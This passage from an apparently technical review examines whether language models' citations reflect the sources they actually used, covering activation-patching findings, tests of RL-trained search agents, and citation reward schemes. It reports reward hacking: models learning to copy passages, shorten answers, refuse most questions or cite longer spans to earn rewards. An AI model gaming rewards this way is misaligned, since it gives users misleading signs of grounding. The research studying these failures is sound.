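On questions and documents in five languages, the best version agreed with human judgments 86.7% of the time. TRUE, the model that ALCE uses to judge support, reached 84.2% with the help of machine translation. The human judges decided whether a document supported an answer, not whether the model had used it, so this comparison measures citation correctness. The case for faithfulness is instead that the method takes its scores from the calculation that produced the answer.

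van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, investigated how Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to add a citation. They gave it short factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a random fact about something else. They then used activation patching, which replaces some of the model's internal activations in one run with those from the other. After the model had written the answer, they measured its preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

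score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If patching part of the irrelevant run raises the preference to 1, the score is 3/6, so that part restores half of the difference.

Citing depended on many components spread across the model. An early layer appeared to detect that the document and the question mentioned the same thing, such as Uganda. Changing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or prevent the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the citation may come from matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

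This would help explain why planting a name can attract a citation. But matching names looked important partly because the experiment's irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would better test whether the model checks more than the name. Matching names is also a sensible first step in deciding whether a document is relevant. The paper's evidence about the answer is mixed, since it also reports a cluster of effects at the answer's position.

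Changing the components' strength gives better evidence that citing and answering are separate processes. A 20% increase in the output of the components that promote citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on answer accuracy. A 40% reduction in the output of the components that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may still share components. They studied only one model, mostly with a single document at a time.

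### Rewarding correct answers

Researchers often train search agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct final answers. An agent that learned to rely on its sources this way might also learn to cite them faithfully. To find out, Khan and Bhuyan ran the planting test on three agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows how often each model cited a relevant passage that it had not cited before the passage was doctored.

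| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did detectably better than the base model. The only statistically significant change was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse. The samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. Training is therefore unlikely to have halved the rate on Natural Questions or HAGRID, but a smaller improvement could have gone undetected. On RAGTruth, where the rate was too low to fall by 7 points, the confidence intervals allow an improvement of at most 0.7 points.

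The result makes sense, because these rewards are the same whichever passage the agent cites. But the agents had learned to search over several turns, and Khan and Bhuyan tested them on five fixed passages instead. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. Khan and Bhuyan also didn't test a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so their results can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the other training.

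### Rewarding support and use

Training can reward citations directly, but most such rewards measure whether the source supports the claim. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains agents to write research reports, a language model gives each cited claim 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and none otherwise. *REFACT* (2026) found that rewarding the right format and correct answers brought only modest and inconsistent gains. Its models performed best on average when it also rewarded citing traceable content that could answer the question. A model that answers from memory and then finds a good source could still earn these rewards.

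Rewarding a model for sentences that its sources support can also teach it to copy. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), Pham, Vu and colleagues rewarded a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. That share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of words copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. The score for correct answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. With an added penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

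Their remedy credits a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it adds something to the question and the passages support it. It also scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the error rate for the models' own sentences fell by 38% at the median, and the number of supported sentences they wrote rose by 46%.

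This makes answers more informative, but it doesn't reward the model for using the passages it cites. A sentence written from memory gets full credit if a passage agrees with it, while a long copied sentence gets none, even though its exact wording is good evidence that the passage influenced the answer.

*SelfCite* comes closer to rewarding use. For a statement r, cited sentences E and all the supplied text C, its reward is

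reward = ln P(r | E) − ln P(r | C without E)

Suppose the model would write the statement with probability 0.8 given only the cited sentences and 0.1 given everything else. The reward is then ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.08. If the model already knows the fact and the second probability is 0.75, the reward is only about 0.06.

The method generates up to ten possible citations for each statement, selects the one with the highest reward, and trains the model to prefer it to the original. Because it only compares citations for the same statement with each other, it still selects one when all the rewards are close to zero. It therefore doesn't teach the model to leave out the citation when the model answered from memory.

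In an early version of the training, the model also learned the shortcut of citing more text, because the selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals. On one dataset, its citation precision fell to 62.9%. Adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training data removed this incentive and raised precision to 82.3%.

With this training, and the same selection step repeated when the model answers, the combined score for citation recall and precision rose from 73.8 to 79.1. ContextCite scored 68.9 on the same benchmark, even with 256 versions of each input. But the benchmark measures whether the cited source supports the answer, so a method would lose points for correctly identifying a source that the model used but misread. Neither score shows how often the model actually used the sources cited.

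Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training, by penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would discourage citing by word matching without needing a second model as a judge. However, a model could avoid the penalty by checking more carefully which passage supports an answer it already had. Training could discourage this too by including passages altered to give a different answer, and penalising the model for citing such a passage while repeating the answer it remembers.
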